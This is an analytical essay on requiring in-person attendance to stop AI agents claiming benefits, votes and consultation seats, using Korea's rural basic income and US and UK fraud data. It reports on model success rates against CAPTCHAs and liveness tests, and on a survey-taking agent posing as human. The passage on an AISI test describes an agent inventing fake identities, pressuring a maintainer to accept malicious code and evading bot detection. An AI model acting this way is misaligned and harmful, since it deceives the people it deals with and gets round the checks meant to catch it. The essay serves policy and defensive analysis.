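# Requiring physical presence to keep AI agents from claiming benefits, votes and seats meant for people

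## What an in-person check can and cannot prove

A physical-presence rule requires people to turn up somewhere before they can collect a payment, cast a vote or speak at a public meeting. Many institutions have let such rules lapse, since a web form costs less to run and spares people a trip. AI agents are software systems that pursue a goal over many steps, such as filling in forms, sending messages or hiring help. Because they can complete a web form too, the old rules have a new purpose.

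To slow population loss in the countryside, South Korea is giving every resident of selected rural counties 150,000 won a month (about $98) in local gift certificates during 2026 and 2027, whatever their age or income, according to The Asia Business Daily's *University Students and Office Workers Also Eligible for "Rural Basic Income"*. Cheongyang, one of the first ten counties, had confirmed 24,330 actual residents when it began paying in February, according to the same newspaper's *Cheongyang County to Provide All Residents with Monthly 150,000 Won "Basic Income"*. Applicants go to a local welfare office. If Cheongyang took claims on a website instead, someone could have AI agents file for 5,000 people who had moved away or never applied, using stolen registration numbers, generated selfies and a separate phone number for each. If the county paid those claims, it would lose 750 million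 won a month.

Cheongyang's payment is a human-only benefit, meaning a payment, vote, seat or right to be heard that an institution intends for human beings, usually one share each. False claims for money drain a budget, false votes cancel real ones, and fake voices in a consultation mislead whoever is trying to learn what people think. In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, the Georgetown researcher DiResta describes how the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel dropped a new logo after an online backlash in which, by one analysis, bots posted 49% of the negative comments.

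In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants to collect many shares. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose AI agents deal with other organisations' agents, gives the example of an agent that registers many identities and has them vouch for one another until it looks like a popular, well-reviewed trading partner. The framework proposes giving each person at most one root credential and tying every agent to the person it works for, which means somebody has to check the people. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, cites the computer scientist Douceur's result that a Sybil attack is always possible where no central authority certifies identities.

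People tend to lump together five separate facts that an authority might check. Humanness means that the claimant is a human being. Uniqueness means that the claimant has not already claimed under another name or token. Identity means that the claimant is the person named in a record, and eligibility means that the named person meets the program's conditions. Control means that the person who qualified decides how the benefit, vote or credential is used.

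Not every benefit calls for all five. In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, Ford (2020) argues that online voting needs no identity check, because identity papers and attributes can be lost or transferred, while a body cannot. It needs only humanness, uniqueness and the voter's own free choice. That suits a borderless online community but would not suit Cheongyang, where a day-tripper from Seoul is human and has no claim to the money.

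The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) divide identity checks into three steps: establishing that the claimed identity picks out one real person among the people served, confirming that the evidence is genuine, and confirming that the applicant is the rightful owner of that evidence. The guidelines expressly exclude the question of whether that person is entitled to a benefit. Their "on-site attended" category is also looser than strict physical co-presence, which requires the claimant and a verifier, or other witnesses, to be physically in the same place at the same time. In an on-site attended session, the official may appear on the screen of a kiosk.

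### The argument for presence

The case for making claimants appear has five premises.

1. Remote checks no longer keep software out at a tolerable cost.
2. Software cannot put a human body in a room.
3. A body is in one place at a time, so a verifier can count each person once.
4. Whoever attends also controls what they obtain.
5. The burden on entitled people is smaller than the harm that the rule prevents.

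If all five premises are true, an institution that gives out a benefit meant only for people should require claimants to appear in person. But the premises are of very different kinds, and some are much safer than others.

Premise 1 depends largely on what counts as a "tolerable cost". Porcelli cites a program that passes every challenge in reCAPTCHA v2, a widely used test for telling people from bots, in no more attempts than a person needs. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) warned that AI could already fake a selfie with a matching driving licence. Institutions can make their tests harder, but then more people fail them. The lower two of NIST's three levels of assurance still allow an applicant to complete the whole process online without meeting staff. Only the highest requires an attended session on site and a biometric such as a fingerprint. In effect, the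 US standards body accepts the premise for its most sensitive transactions and rejects it for the rest.

Premise 2, that software cannot be physically present, is the firmest of the five. Adler and colleagues rely on it for their personhood credential, a digital token showing that its holder is a real and unique person without revealing who. An issuer can insist on an offline step because AI systems "cannot convincingly mimic people offline". But an agent with money can pay somebody to go. Premise 2 is still true in that case but doesn't stop the agent, so the check depends heavily on premise 4, that whoever attends also controls what they obtain. Whether that holds depends on what people will sell and who can bully them.

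Premise 3 has a gap. Ford correctly observes that "real people still (at present) have only one physical body each", but a man with one body can still visit the Cheongyang office on Monday and again on Thursday under another name. To count him only once, the county must either gather everyone behind closed doors at the same moment or keep a record that lets it recognize him when he returns. Ford proposes the first option with his pseudonym parties, which are public gatherings where each attendee gets exactly one anonymous, expiring token.

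Premise 5 is a sum, and one can at least write it down. Let N be the number of entitled people, c the cost of the trip to each, x the share who lose the benefit because they cannot make the trip, L what each of them loses, F the number of false claims that the rule stops and v the value of one. The rule is worth having when

F × v > N × c + x × N × L.

Cheongyang has 24,330 residents, and two full years of payments come to 3.6 million won each. This example assumes that each resident's trip costs 20,000 won and that the rule shuts out 2% of entitled people, who would have managed online. If a payment wrongly refused is as bad as a payment wrongly made, the rule breaks even once it stops about 620 false claims. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is about 1,600. The rule is worthwhile in both cases against 5,000 false residents, but it only causes losses if nobody is making false claims.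 This estimate leaves out staff and office costs, and the 2% is a guess that real programs would need to replace with a measurement.

### Five applicants at a desk

Now put five people in front of a clerk, all of them applying for a payment with an income limit.

| Applicant | Fact in doubt | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A woman who is entitled to the payment | None | There is nothing to catch |
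| A man carrying another man's papers | Identity | A comparison of his face with the issuer's record |
| A man on his second visit, under a new name | Uniqueness | A comparison with everyone who enrolled earlier |
| A woman who leaves out part of her income | Eligibility | Records from employers and banks |
| A man whom somebody is paying to hand over his card afterwards | Control | Very little at the desk |

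All five claimants are people who attended in person. A rule that required only attendance would pay them all. It would turn away only AI agents, which have no body, and entitled people who cannot make the journey.

Attendance also makes other checks easier. The man with the stolen papers has to show his own face in a building where someone can detain him. NIST reserves its highest level for attended sessions partly to counter advanced forgery and theft of evidence. Ford is more sceptical. He argues that a determined fraudster needs only one office worker he can confuse, bribe or extort, and can then build a false identity on the paper that worker accepts. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* also warns that collusion is possible whenever staff take part in the process.

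Requiring attendance limits how quickly one person can make repeated false claims. Ford points out that one documented history of a person does not rule out a second documented history of the same person, so good papers will not expose someone claiming twice. He still has to travel and queue, though. If each visit takes half an hour, he can make sixteen in a working day, and 5,000 false claims would take him more than 300 days, whereas software can file its claims in parallel.

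An in-person check does least to stop people who understate their income, because they can claim under their own names and show their own faces. This is the most common kind of fraud in some systems. *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), puts overpayments through fraud and error at £9.9 billion, or 3.2% of benefit spending. GB News' *DWP crisis as nearly £10BILLION lost to benefit payment fraud and errors* attributes over 60% of the fraud to earnings, undeclared capital and breaches of the rules on living with a partner. According to a passage of the DWP report that The Canary quotes, under-declared earnings remained the largest cause of fraud in Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, though the rate fell from 2.2% to 1.5% in a year.

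Korea's pilot has no income test, so the equivalent of this woman there is someone who registers an address in the county but keeps living in Seoul. When the government added seven counties in June 2026, Herald Business reported that callers were asking one county whether changing a registered address would be enough. *농어촌기본소득 시범지역의 인구 추세 변화와 의의* (Sim and Kim, 2026), a Korean study of population trends in the pilot, found that the registered population of the first ten counties rose 4.93% between September 2025 and June 2026, from 318,841 to 334,547, while comparable counties stagnated or shrank. Sim and Kim read the rise as a real reversal, partly because fewer people were leaving. Officials cannot tell from the register, or from one visit to the welfare office, how many of the extra 15,706 people actually live there. The government therefore requires 30 days of actual residence before an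 application and at least three days a week in the county, sends out village survey teams, and can fine false claimants up to five times what they took. Physical presence does prove eligibility in this program, because eligibility depends on where people spend their time, but it has to be checked repeatedly where they live.

A man who sells his card passes every test the clerk can run, because he is human, is claiming for the first time, gives his own name and qualifies. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on the cost of Sybil attacks, classes pseudonym parties and similar schemes as admission controls, which restrict the creation of new identities but do little about how influence builds up afterwards. Its guarantees for credentials tied to a person hold only to the extent that people cannot resell or share the credentials or generate them with software. For much the same reason, Adler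 and colleagues ask issuers to make credentials expire or to re-check their holders regularly. Requiring attendance does change what an attacker has to pay for. Someone running 5,000 fake residents used to need computing time and a list of stolen numbers, and now needs a willing human for each share, or a few humans using many names if the office keeps poor records.

### Three roles for AI

AI can be involved in a claim in three ways, and a presence rule affects each differently. In one, an agent claims for itself and holds the account, with no entitled person behind the claim. The agent has no right to the benefit, because AI agents lack legal personhood and take their identity from a human or an organisation (*AI Identity*, 2026), but it can still try. DiResta describes MJ Rathbun, an agent that offered code to the charting program matplotlib. When a maintainer turned the code down, the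 agent published a personal attack on him, and its human creator proved hard to find. Requiring attendance stops an agent like this unless it hires someone to attend.

A person who decides to steal can also use AI to write applications and forge faces. Requiring attendance makes the generated faces useless and sharply reduces the number of claims the fraudster can make, but the fraudster can still walk in with forged papers. This sort of fraud long predates AI, and people can use someone else's papers in person without any software. False claims in a government database therefore do not show by themselves whether an agent, a script or a room full of people typed them.

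The woman at the top of the table, who is entitled to the benefit, may have authorized an agent to find the program, fill in the form and book her appointment. All five facts are still true of her, so a ban on software would penalize her although she did nothing wrong. A presence rule lets her keep the help with the form, but she must still make the trip herself. Porcelli's proposal for the web similarly lets a person have a program act within their own quota, and sites refuse only the programs that nobody vouches for.

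An AI assistant can go from helping a person to deciding for them. DiResta distinguishes agents that act as a person, on behalf of a person, and instead of a person, using their own judgment. She calls it "attribution collapse" when outsiders can no longer tell which is happening. A voter who lets an agent look up polling hours keeps control of her vote, but if she lets it choose the candidate, she has arguably given up control without any bribe or theft. Porcelli concedes that his own system cannot tell a rented-out token from one lent to the owner's personal assistant. A clerk who saw both owners in person months earlier could not have made that distinction either.

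## How AI agents pass remote checks, and what a false claim costs

An office that takes claims online can ask the claimant to answer security questions, solve a puzzle, confirm a phone number, photograph a driving licence, take a selfie or talk to an official by video. Each check depends on a task that is easy for real claimants and hard for impostors. Premise 1 of the argument for presence was that such checks no longer keep software out at a tolerable cost. This is true of some checks and doubtful for others, and how much the weak ones matter depends on the money at stake.

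### From security questions to video calls

Security questions, such as a mother's maiden name or the make of a first car, work only if nobody but the real person knows the answers. Burris (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jordan Burris*, told a US House subcommittee in July that after more than a decade of data breaches, anyone can search for or buy many of the answers, yet parts of the federal government still rely on the questions. Burris heads the public-sector business of Socure, which sells the identity checks he recommends instead, and most of his fraud figures come from Socure's own research. He gives no failure rate for the questions, but says private companies have mostly stopped using them where their own money is at risk. Thieves were beating this check before generative AI existed, but language models let them work faster, because one program can fill in the form for thousands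 of stolen names.

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out every picture of a bridge. Models that can read images have made CAPTCHAs less effective. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle on simulated web pages. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% on clean pages, 79% on cluttered pages and 62% of a harder set. Some pages were then set to record how the solver clicked and dragged, and to reject correct answers reached in an implausible way. On the eight kinds of puzzle that allow this, Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 24%, and the top score was 45%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study tested GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6 by July, so 45% is probably a low estimate for today's agents.

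Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, ran seven models on 18 kinds of CAPTCHA to work out what the puzzles cost an attacker. For the 11 kinds that the models solved reliably, most of which mainly require recognizing something, each success cost less than 10 cents. On six kinds that need exact placement, ordering or counting, average success was below 20%. GPT-5 once added up a set of dice to 92 when the answer was 69. But giving GPT-5 two worked examples raised its score on one of the six, a rotation puzzle, from 0% to 50%. Even a puzzle that no model can solve costs an attacker very little, because services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs charge between half a cent and two cents per puzzle.

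Asking claimants to confirm a phone number or email address is a weak check, because fraudsters can get both in bulk and use generative AI to invent names and histories to go with them. Burris describes one ring that bought 340 internet domains, generated 24,148 invented identities and sent 35,894 applications to government and commercial targets within about 30 days. In another case, a single phone number was used on 987 applications in a month. Counting applications per number would have revealed this, but they were spread over 25 states, about 40 each, so an office that looked only at its own files could have missed most of the pattern.

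Uploading a photograph of an identity document is a stronger check in theory, but it relies on forgeries being difficult to make and on software being able to spot them in a picture. Image generators have made forging easier, and the software is often poor. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven commercial systems in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, one system met the target for rejecting forgeries, a different one met the target for accepting genuine documents, and none met both. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) reports that the test used more than 2,000 documents from 24 states and that nearly half of the systems did no better than chance. Microblink sells document checks and advertises its own result, so it benefits from its rivals'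 poor scores, but the trade press reports similar overall results.

In a selfie check, software compares the selfie with the photograph on the document and tests for liveness, meaning that a living person is in front of the camera and not a printout, a screen or a mask. The comparison works fairly well. DHS tried systems from 16 vendors on 1,632 volunteers, and five vendors met every goal, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Liveness tests vary widely, according to Biometric Update, so a program's safety depends heavily on which product it bought. The best of 18 systems let through none of the attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. In an earlier DHS round, four systems stopped every attack and the median error rate was 2%,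 but one system missed 88% of screens and printouts (Biometric Update).

These liveness scores cover only printouts, masks and other things an impostor holds up to a camera, not generated video fed to the software in place of the camera's picture. With this general danger in mind, Adler and colleagues asked standards bodies in 2024 to reconsider their confidence in selfie checks not backed by other evidence.

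In a live video interview, an official relies on seeing a face that answers in real time. Adler and colleagues counted such interviews among the checks that capable AI could defeat, because software can generate a lifelike person who talks. The DHS rally had tracks for matching, documents and liveness but none for interviews, so the case against video is based more on argument than on a measured failure rate. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wants people who claim unemployment insurance to complete some activity in person, but would accept video from those who live far from an office. Interviews also limit the number of claims, because an office has only so many officials to answer calls, even if an agent can hold a thousand at once.

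### Software posing as people

Online surveys are a good place to look for agents that pass as people, because survey companies pay each respondent a small sum and protect those payments largely with remote checks. Westwood (2025), a political scientist at Dartmouth, built a survey-taking agent for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. Westwood gave it a prompt of about 500 words and, for each run, a made-up identity, with an age, income, education, party and home state. The agent remembered its earlier answers to stay consistent, and it could move the mouse and type letter by letter, with plausible mistakes.

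Westwood gave the agent 20 standard attention checks 300 times each, and it passed 99.8% of the 6,000 trials. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for software and hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. To save time, Westwood collected most answers directly from the model, without the typing and mouse movements, so the 99.8% measures only how human the answers looked. He also calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents could have changed who led in each of seven national polls, averaging 1,599 respondents, before the 2024 US election.

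In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on 211 people whom they surveyed in person, and kept the five that caught agents without flagging many humans. The best one measured typing behaviour, such as whether the rhythm was too fast or too even. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five. Every commercial agent that worked alone failed at least one, even with an extended version of Westwood's prompt, and so did six agents that outside experts had built without seeing the tests. None of these agents ran Westwood's typing software, which he withheld from publication, so his agent might have been harder to catch.

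Zhang and colleagues then ran the five tests on seven survey platforms. The share of respondents who failed ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on the service that draws on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate was not statistically different from the rate among people surveyed in person. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in text. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on another study, which found that AI had not yet infiltrated the data, though two of its authors work for Prolific. Both studies suggest that platforms that screen their members well can still keep most agents out.

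One agent, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey, was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes to finish, compared with about 8 for people, and cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would use it to earn money from surveys, but that reasoning may not hold for welfare payments, which are worth much more than $1.

People had told all of these agents to pose as human. In July 2026 an agent did so without such an instruction. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of seven models on a hacking challenge over 122 runs, with internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software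 project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When challenged in public, it also considered starting again under a new identity. According to The Record, it used anonymity tools to get past bot detection when it set up its accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub. A human reviewer rejected the code.

This was a Sybil attack, which the agent came up with as a way to reach another goal. AISI reports that the behaviour was rare and appeared under permissive conditions. AISI left open whether the agent thought its targets were real, and saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

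There appears to be no documented case of an agent claiming a public benefit on its own initiative. The fraud rings in Burris's testimony were people who used AI to invent identities and file applications. The AISI case makes such a claim easier to imagine, because someone could tell an agent to raise money without specifying how. For now, a welfare office should expect the AI used in fraudulent claims to be directed by people.

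### The price of an attempt

A false claim pays when its chance of success times the benefit exceeds what the attempt costs. If p is the chance, B the benefit and a the cost of one attempt, the claim is worth making when

p × B > a.

Suppose the benefit is $1,500 and an automated attempt costs $1, including the stolen record, the phone number and the computing. The fraudster breaks even if 1 in 1,500 attempts succeeds, or about 0.07%.

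The $1 cost per attempt is an assumption. Burris says that generating a new identity costs "pocket change", and Westwood's agent spent about five cents per survey. The table shows how the break-even point changes with the cost of an attempt, for a benefit of $1,500.

| Cost of one attempt | Basis | Break-even chance of success | Share of false claims the office must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | Westwood's agent, per survey | 0.003% | 99.997% |
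| $1 | Assumption | 0.07% | 99.93% |
| $6.23 | The agent that beat Zhang and colleagues' tests | 0.42% | 99.58% |
| $100 | Assumption: somebody has to travel and queue | 6.7% | 93.3% |

Burris says Socure catches up to 99% of fraud in some of the riskiest groups it serves, while still verifying as many as 98% of legitimate applicants. If the 99% figure is right, a false claim that costs $1 to attempt still brings in $15 on average. If the office doubles its effort and catches 99.5%, the average return is still $7.50, and a fraudster can make up the difference by sending twice as many claims. If the office instead leaves detection at 99% and raises the cost of each attempt to $20, he loses $5 on the average claim and has no reason to continue. So when attempts are cheap, the marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more attempt, matters more than the detection rate.

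Better detection still reduces a program's losses. A fraudster with 10,000 stolen names takes $150,000 from an office that misses 1% of false claims, and $15,000 from one that misses 0.1%. He spends $10,000 in both cases, so he profits and will return when he has more names. Biometric Update reports testimony at the same House hearing that online sellers offer ready-made identity packages for student-aid fraud, sometimes with a forged school transcript and help moving the money.

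Combining several mediocre checks helps less than it might seem to. Suppose, roughly in line with the tests above, that an agent passes a CAPTCHA 45% of the time, gets a forged document past the software 50% of the time and beats the liveness test 2% of the time. The liveness test provides nearly all of the protection. If the checks fail independently, the agent passes all three 0.45% of the time, which is almost seven times the break-even rate for a $1 attempt.

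The sum also leaves out the burden that failed claims put on the office. The Niskanen Center worries most about AI automating mundane fraud, because a flood of fraudulent applications can overwhelm a state unemployment office even if a person would recognize each one as fraudulent. If a clerk needs 15 minutes to reject a claim, 10,000 claims take 2,500 hours, more than a year of one person's work, while people entitled to benefits wait for them.

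Small regular payments aren't much safer than large single ones, because the benefit in the formula is the total a false claimant receives before somebody finds out. A false resident of Cheongyang whom nobody notices would collect about $2,350 over the two years of the pilot.

Under an in-person rule, anyone attempting a false claim has to travel and risk arrest, a risk that someone filing from another country hardly faces. The Niskanen Center makes a similar case for the rule, conceding that people could still commit fraud but arguing that they could no longer do it at scale.

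### Whether better remote checks are enough

Defenders of remote checks can reasonably reply that programs should buy better ones. The best liveness systems stopped every attack that DHS tried. Wang and colleagues redesigned a CAPTCHA that leading models had solved more than 95% of the time, and the models' success rate fell to 0% once it required counting and exact placement. If a program can get p down to zero, the price of an attempt doesn't matter, and nobody has to make a trip.

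But a test in which no attack succeeds gives only an estimate of the failure rate. As a rule of thumb, if a system stops all of n independent attacks, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If it stops 300 attacks, for example, the rate could be about 1%, which is 15 times what a fraudster needs in the example above. To show that the rate is below 0.07%, a tester would have to run about 4,500 attacks without one success. Attackers can also improve with practice. The agent that beat Zhang and colleagues' tests went from almost no chance of success to near certainty because its designer knew the tests and could practise. A welfare program's checks stay in place for years and anyone can apply, so attackers have plenty of opportunities to practise. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their tests, and Burris similarly wants continuous testing in place of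 one-time certification. This seems right, but it means a program has to keep paying for good checks.

Stricter software also turns away more genuine applicants. When the US Department of Education began screening student-aid applications for identity risk in April 2026, more than 92% of legitimate applicants passed automatically, according to Burris, whose company supported the project. The other applicants, fewer than 8%, may have had to take a further step.

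Cryptographic identity documents are a more promising answer. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group, recommends mobile driving licences and other digital credentials that software can verify. The issuing state signs the licence data with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A convincing picture is then useless to a forger, who would have to break the signature or steal the holder's phone. This removes the weakness of uploaded documents and most of the weakness of selfies.

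Many people still don't have such licences. MeriTalk (2026) reported a bipartisan bill in February that would give states grants to modernize their identity systems. Biometric Update reports that the US Treasury plans guidance on how banks may use digital credentials. A digital licence is only as reliable as the check the state made before issuing it. If the state required the holder to visit an office once, the benefit program is relying indirectly on that proof of physical presence. An AI agent running on the holder's phone could still present the licence, even with little attention from the holder.

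Data matching compares each claim with records that the agency or another agency already holds, so it doesn't depend on spotting the impostor during the application. Burris cites a Treasury pilot that checked payments against the full federal death records and prevented or recovered $113.5 million in its first year, about 23 times what the pilot cost. By fiscal year 2024, only about 4% of federal programs had completed the legal steps for access to all of the Treasury's matching data, so matching could be used much more widely. Death records and wage files are also much harder for a language model to get past than a security question. They work best against claims in the names of dead or invented people, and against people who hide a job. A living person's stolen details match every file because they are genuine, and by Burris's figures, fraudsters who target government programs prefer them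 to invented identities by almost four to one.

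## Fraud in programs that stopped seeing applicants

Since 2020, American unemployment insurance, American student aid and Britain's Universal Credit have all paid large numbers of people whom no official had met. All three lost a lot of money to fraud, and some officials have since tried to bring back office visits, as the US Social Security Administration did in 2025. These losses are limited evidence about AI agents, because much of the theft happened before agents existed and some of the thieves used real people who could have gone to an office in person.

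### Unemployment insurance in the pandemic

American states pay unemployment insurance to people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. In 2020 and 2021 the states and the federal government paid out over $800 billion, according to *Unemployment Insurance Fraud in the Debit Card Market* (Khetan, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2024). Claimants apply mostly on state websites, giving their name, Social Security number, date of birth and address. Anyone who bought those details could file in a stranger's name, ask for the money on a debit card and do the same in other states. The Labor Department's inspector general found thieves filing in many states at once and using the names of dead people and prisoners, according to AllSides' *Fraudsters likely stole $45.6 billion from U.S. COVID unemployment insurance program* (2022).

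Congress made fraud easier in March 2020 by creating Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, a program for self-employed and gig workers whom ordinary unemployment insurance does not cover. These workers often have no employer who can confirm their wages, so Congress told states to accept applicants' own word about their work. For the first nine months, applicants did not have to send any documents or evidence of earnings, according to Route Fifty's *States were not prepared to face COVID-era UI fraud, congressional report says* (2024). The Labor Department later put the program's improper payment rate at 35.9%.

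States also neglected cheap checks that need no contact with the claimant. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed states for *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* (2024). Fewer than 48% of those that answered were checking the internet addresses that claims came from in April 2020, though over 85% eventually did. The inspector general found many cases in which hundreds of false claims came from a single address. Miller (2026) told a House committee in March that some states had suspended or bypassed their normal fraud controls.

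In 2020, states stopped requiring documents and confirmation from employers, and stopped taking the time to review claims before paying them. They did not give up office visits at that point, since most applications had already moved online. Khetan and colleagues cite an average overpayment rate of 9% in 2019, before these changes, with some states as high as 32%.

Nobody knows how much fraudsters took, and official figures run from $5.3 billion to $191 billion. They differ partly because some count only detected fraud while others also estimate undetected fraud, a distinction that the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance Fraud* (2023) takes from GAO. GAO's first estimate, a floor of $60 billion, applied the lower bound of the regular program's fraud rate to all pandemic spending, and GAO warned readers to treat it with caution. In February 2023 the inspector general estimated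 that over $76 billion had probably gone to fraudsters, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. GAO then matched a sample of payments against other federal databases and, in *Unemployment Insurance*, estimated fraud at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all benefits paid.

| Amount | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| $5.3 billion | Overpayments that states had identified as fraud by March 2023 | GAO |
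| $45.6 billion | Benefits that the inspector general flagged as potentially fraudulent, to April 2022 | Congressional Research Service |
| Over $60 billion | The regular program's fraud rate, at its lower bound, applied to all pandemic programs | GAO |
| Over $76 billion | The inspector general's estimate of money paid to fraudsters | AEI |
| $100–135 billion | GAO's estimate of fraud in all programs, April 2020 to May 2023 | GAO |
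| At least $191 billion | All improper payments, including honest mistakes | Congressional Research Service |

AEI attributes the gap between GAO's last estimate and the inspector general's mainly to the program for the self-employed, for which GAO added its own estimate of fraud. The inspector general also gave a figure of $191 billion, but that is $888 billion of benefits multiplied by an improper payment rate of 21.52%, which includes clerks' errors as well as fraud. The Labor Department told GAO that GAO's range was probably too high. GAO disagreed but conceded that the full extent of the fraud will likely never be known. GAO's range seems more useful than the $5.3 billion figure, which mostly reflects how few cases the states had managed to investigate.

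AI played almost no part in this fraud. The pandemic programs ended in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Hundreds of claims from one internet address might have come from a simple script or from a room of people filing them.

The share of this fraud that was identity theft is harder to estimate. Labor Department guidance distinguishes identity fraud, which uses another person's details, from eligibility fraud, in which people lie about their own circumstances, but GAO's range covers both. The Labor Department's *US Department of Labor helps recover $520 million* describes foreign and domestic criminal organisations applying with stolen identities on a large scale, and most of the inspector general's warning signs also suggest identity theft.

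Requiring claimants to appear in person would have stopped whoever filed hundreds of claims from one address, because he would have had to send hundreds of people or make hundreds of visits himself. It would not have stopped a real decorator who made up the income he claimed to have lost. In-person checks were also barely possible during lockdowns, when unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.8% in April, so for most states the practical choice was between a remote check and no check. Paying first and trying to recover the money later worked badly. By May 2023 the states had reported recovering $1.2 billion of fraudulent payments, about 1% of what GAO estimates was stolen.

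### Identity checks and 84,310 debit cards

Thirty states introduced identity checks at different times between March 2020 and September 2021, so Khetan and colleagues could compare payments in states that had just started checking with payments elsewhere in the same months. They collected the start dates through freedom of information requests to every state's unemployment agency. Their payment data came from Facteus, a company that gathers anonymized debit card records, and covered 35 million transactions between January 2019 and September 2021. They studied 84,310 cards that had each received at least $1,000 in unemployment benefits.

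The researchers had no list of proven frauds, so they used k-means clustering to group cards by similarity. They compared features such as the benefits each card received, the share of spending withdrawn as cash, the hours between a payment and the next withdrawal, and any wages arriving in the same month. Card activity in two of the five groups looked like identity theft. Cards in these groups received about twice as much in benefits as the others, and more than half of their spending was withdrawn as cash. In one of the two groups, the average time between payment and withdrawal was 14 hours. One card received more than $20,000 in a single day.

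Some outside evidence supports the labels. Suspicious cards were more common in areas that reported more identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission, and payments to them followed local job losses less closely than payments to ordinary cards did. The two labeled groups received 11.3% of the benefits in the sample. The same share of the $289.7 billion that the two main pandemic programs paid out would be $32.7 billion.

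After a state started checking identities, payouts to suspicious cards fell by 27% and the number of such cards receiving benefits fell by 20%. Payouts to other cards did not fall significantly. The drop was immediate and lasting. It also appeared when the researchers sorted the cards using only their behaviour before the checks began, since thieves might have changed their habits afterwards. Khetan and colleagues estimate that the country would have saved $9 billion if every state had started checking identities before the pandemic.

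These checks were mostly remote. A typical claimant used a phone to photograph a driving licence or passport and take a selfie. The private companies that ran the checks also offered a live video call with an employee. Most people finished within ten minutes. So the best evidence that identity checks reduce benefit fraud comes from the kind of check that a physical-presence rule would replace. The study did not compare remote checks with office visits, so it doesn't show how much more fraud the visits would have stopped.

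The 27% figure probably understates the checks' effect on the claims they covered. Some states applied the checks only to the regular program and not to the one for self-employed workers, where fraud was worse. Some checked new claims but kept paying old ones. GAO concludes from the second mistake that a control does less when people already on the rolls are exempt.

The study may also overstate how well the checks worked. People who collect benefits on prepaid cards tend to be poorer and often have no bank account, so some honest claimants withdraw cash quickly to pay rent. If the selfie software turned such a person away, the study would have counted this as fraud prevented. Such errors probably don't explain most of the drop, because the benefits on the suspicious cards were unusually large. Still, the finding that "other cards were largely unaffected" is less reassuring for people whose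 spending looks odd than for everyone else, and a loss of one or two percent among ordinary claimants could easily be too small for the method to detect.

All this happened before image generators could produce a convincing driving licence. A state running the same checks today with the weaker products described earlier might not get 27%.

### Ghost students

A ghost student is someone who enrols in a college under a stolen or invented identity to collect financial aid. *Inside the growing student loan fraud scam* (Blake, 2026) explains that the federal government sends grants and loans to the college, which deducts tuition and fees and refunds the rest to the student. Community colleges make good targets because they admit nearly everyone and many of their courses are online. Mwakilishi, a news site for Kenyans abroad, describes gangs that hid their location, took a first payment of about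 $1,000 and kept the fake student enrolled long enough to qualify for loans of up to $10,000.

During the pandemic, the US Department of Education asked less than 1% of applicants to verify their identity. In June 2025 it ordered colleges to see government photo identification from certain first-time applicants, in person or on a live video call. Within the first week, it identified almost 150,000 suspect identities in current applications and alerted the colleges (U.S. Department of Education, 2025). That December, it announced that it had prevented $1 billion in fraud during the year.

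The announcement doesn't explain how the $1 billion was calculated. It must be a projection, because nobody can observe what a blocked applicant would have collected. A careful projection would multiply the number of applicants who failed or abandoned the check by the share who were impostors, the share of those impostors whom colleges would otherwise have paid, and the average payment. For example, with 200,000 such applicants and an average payment of $5,000, the total would be $1 billion if all were impostors whom colleges would have paid. It would be $80 million if 80% were impostors and colleges would have paid one in ten of those impostors.

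The sums investigators have traced suggest that only a small share of fake applicants get paid. The FBI knows of 830,000 fraudulent student-aid accounts and more than $130 million stolen, or about $157 an account, according to ABC News' *'It's appalling': Feds ramp up investigations of 'ghost student' fraud* (2026). The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress, No. 92* (2026) identifies 12,026 student identities whose listed parents were unlikely to be their parents, with a potential loss of almost $3.5 million, or about $290 each. At the FBI's average, thieves would need about 6.4 million fake accounts to take $1 billion, roughly half the number of students who receive federal aid in a year. The average is low partly because colleges and the department caught many of the accounts, so it isn't a fair measure of what would happen with no checks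 at all. Still, it makes $1 billion look like an upper limit on the fraud prevented.

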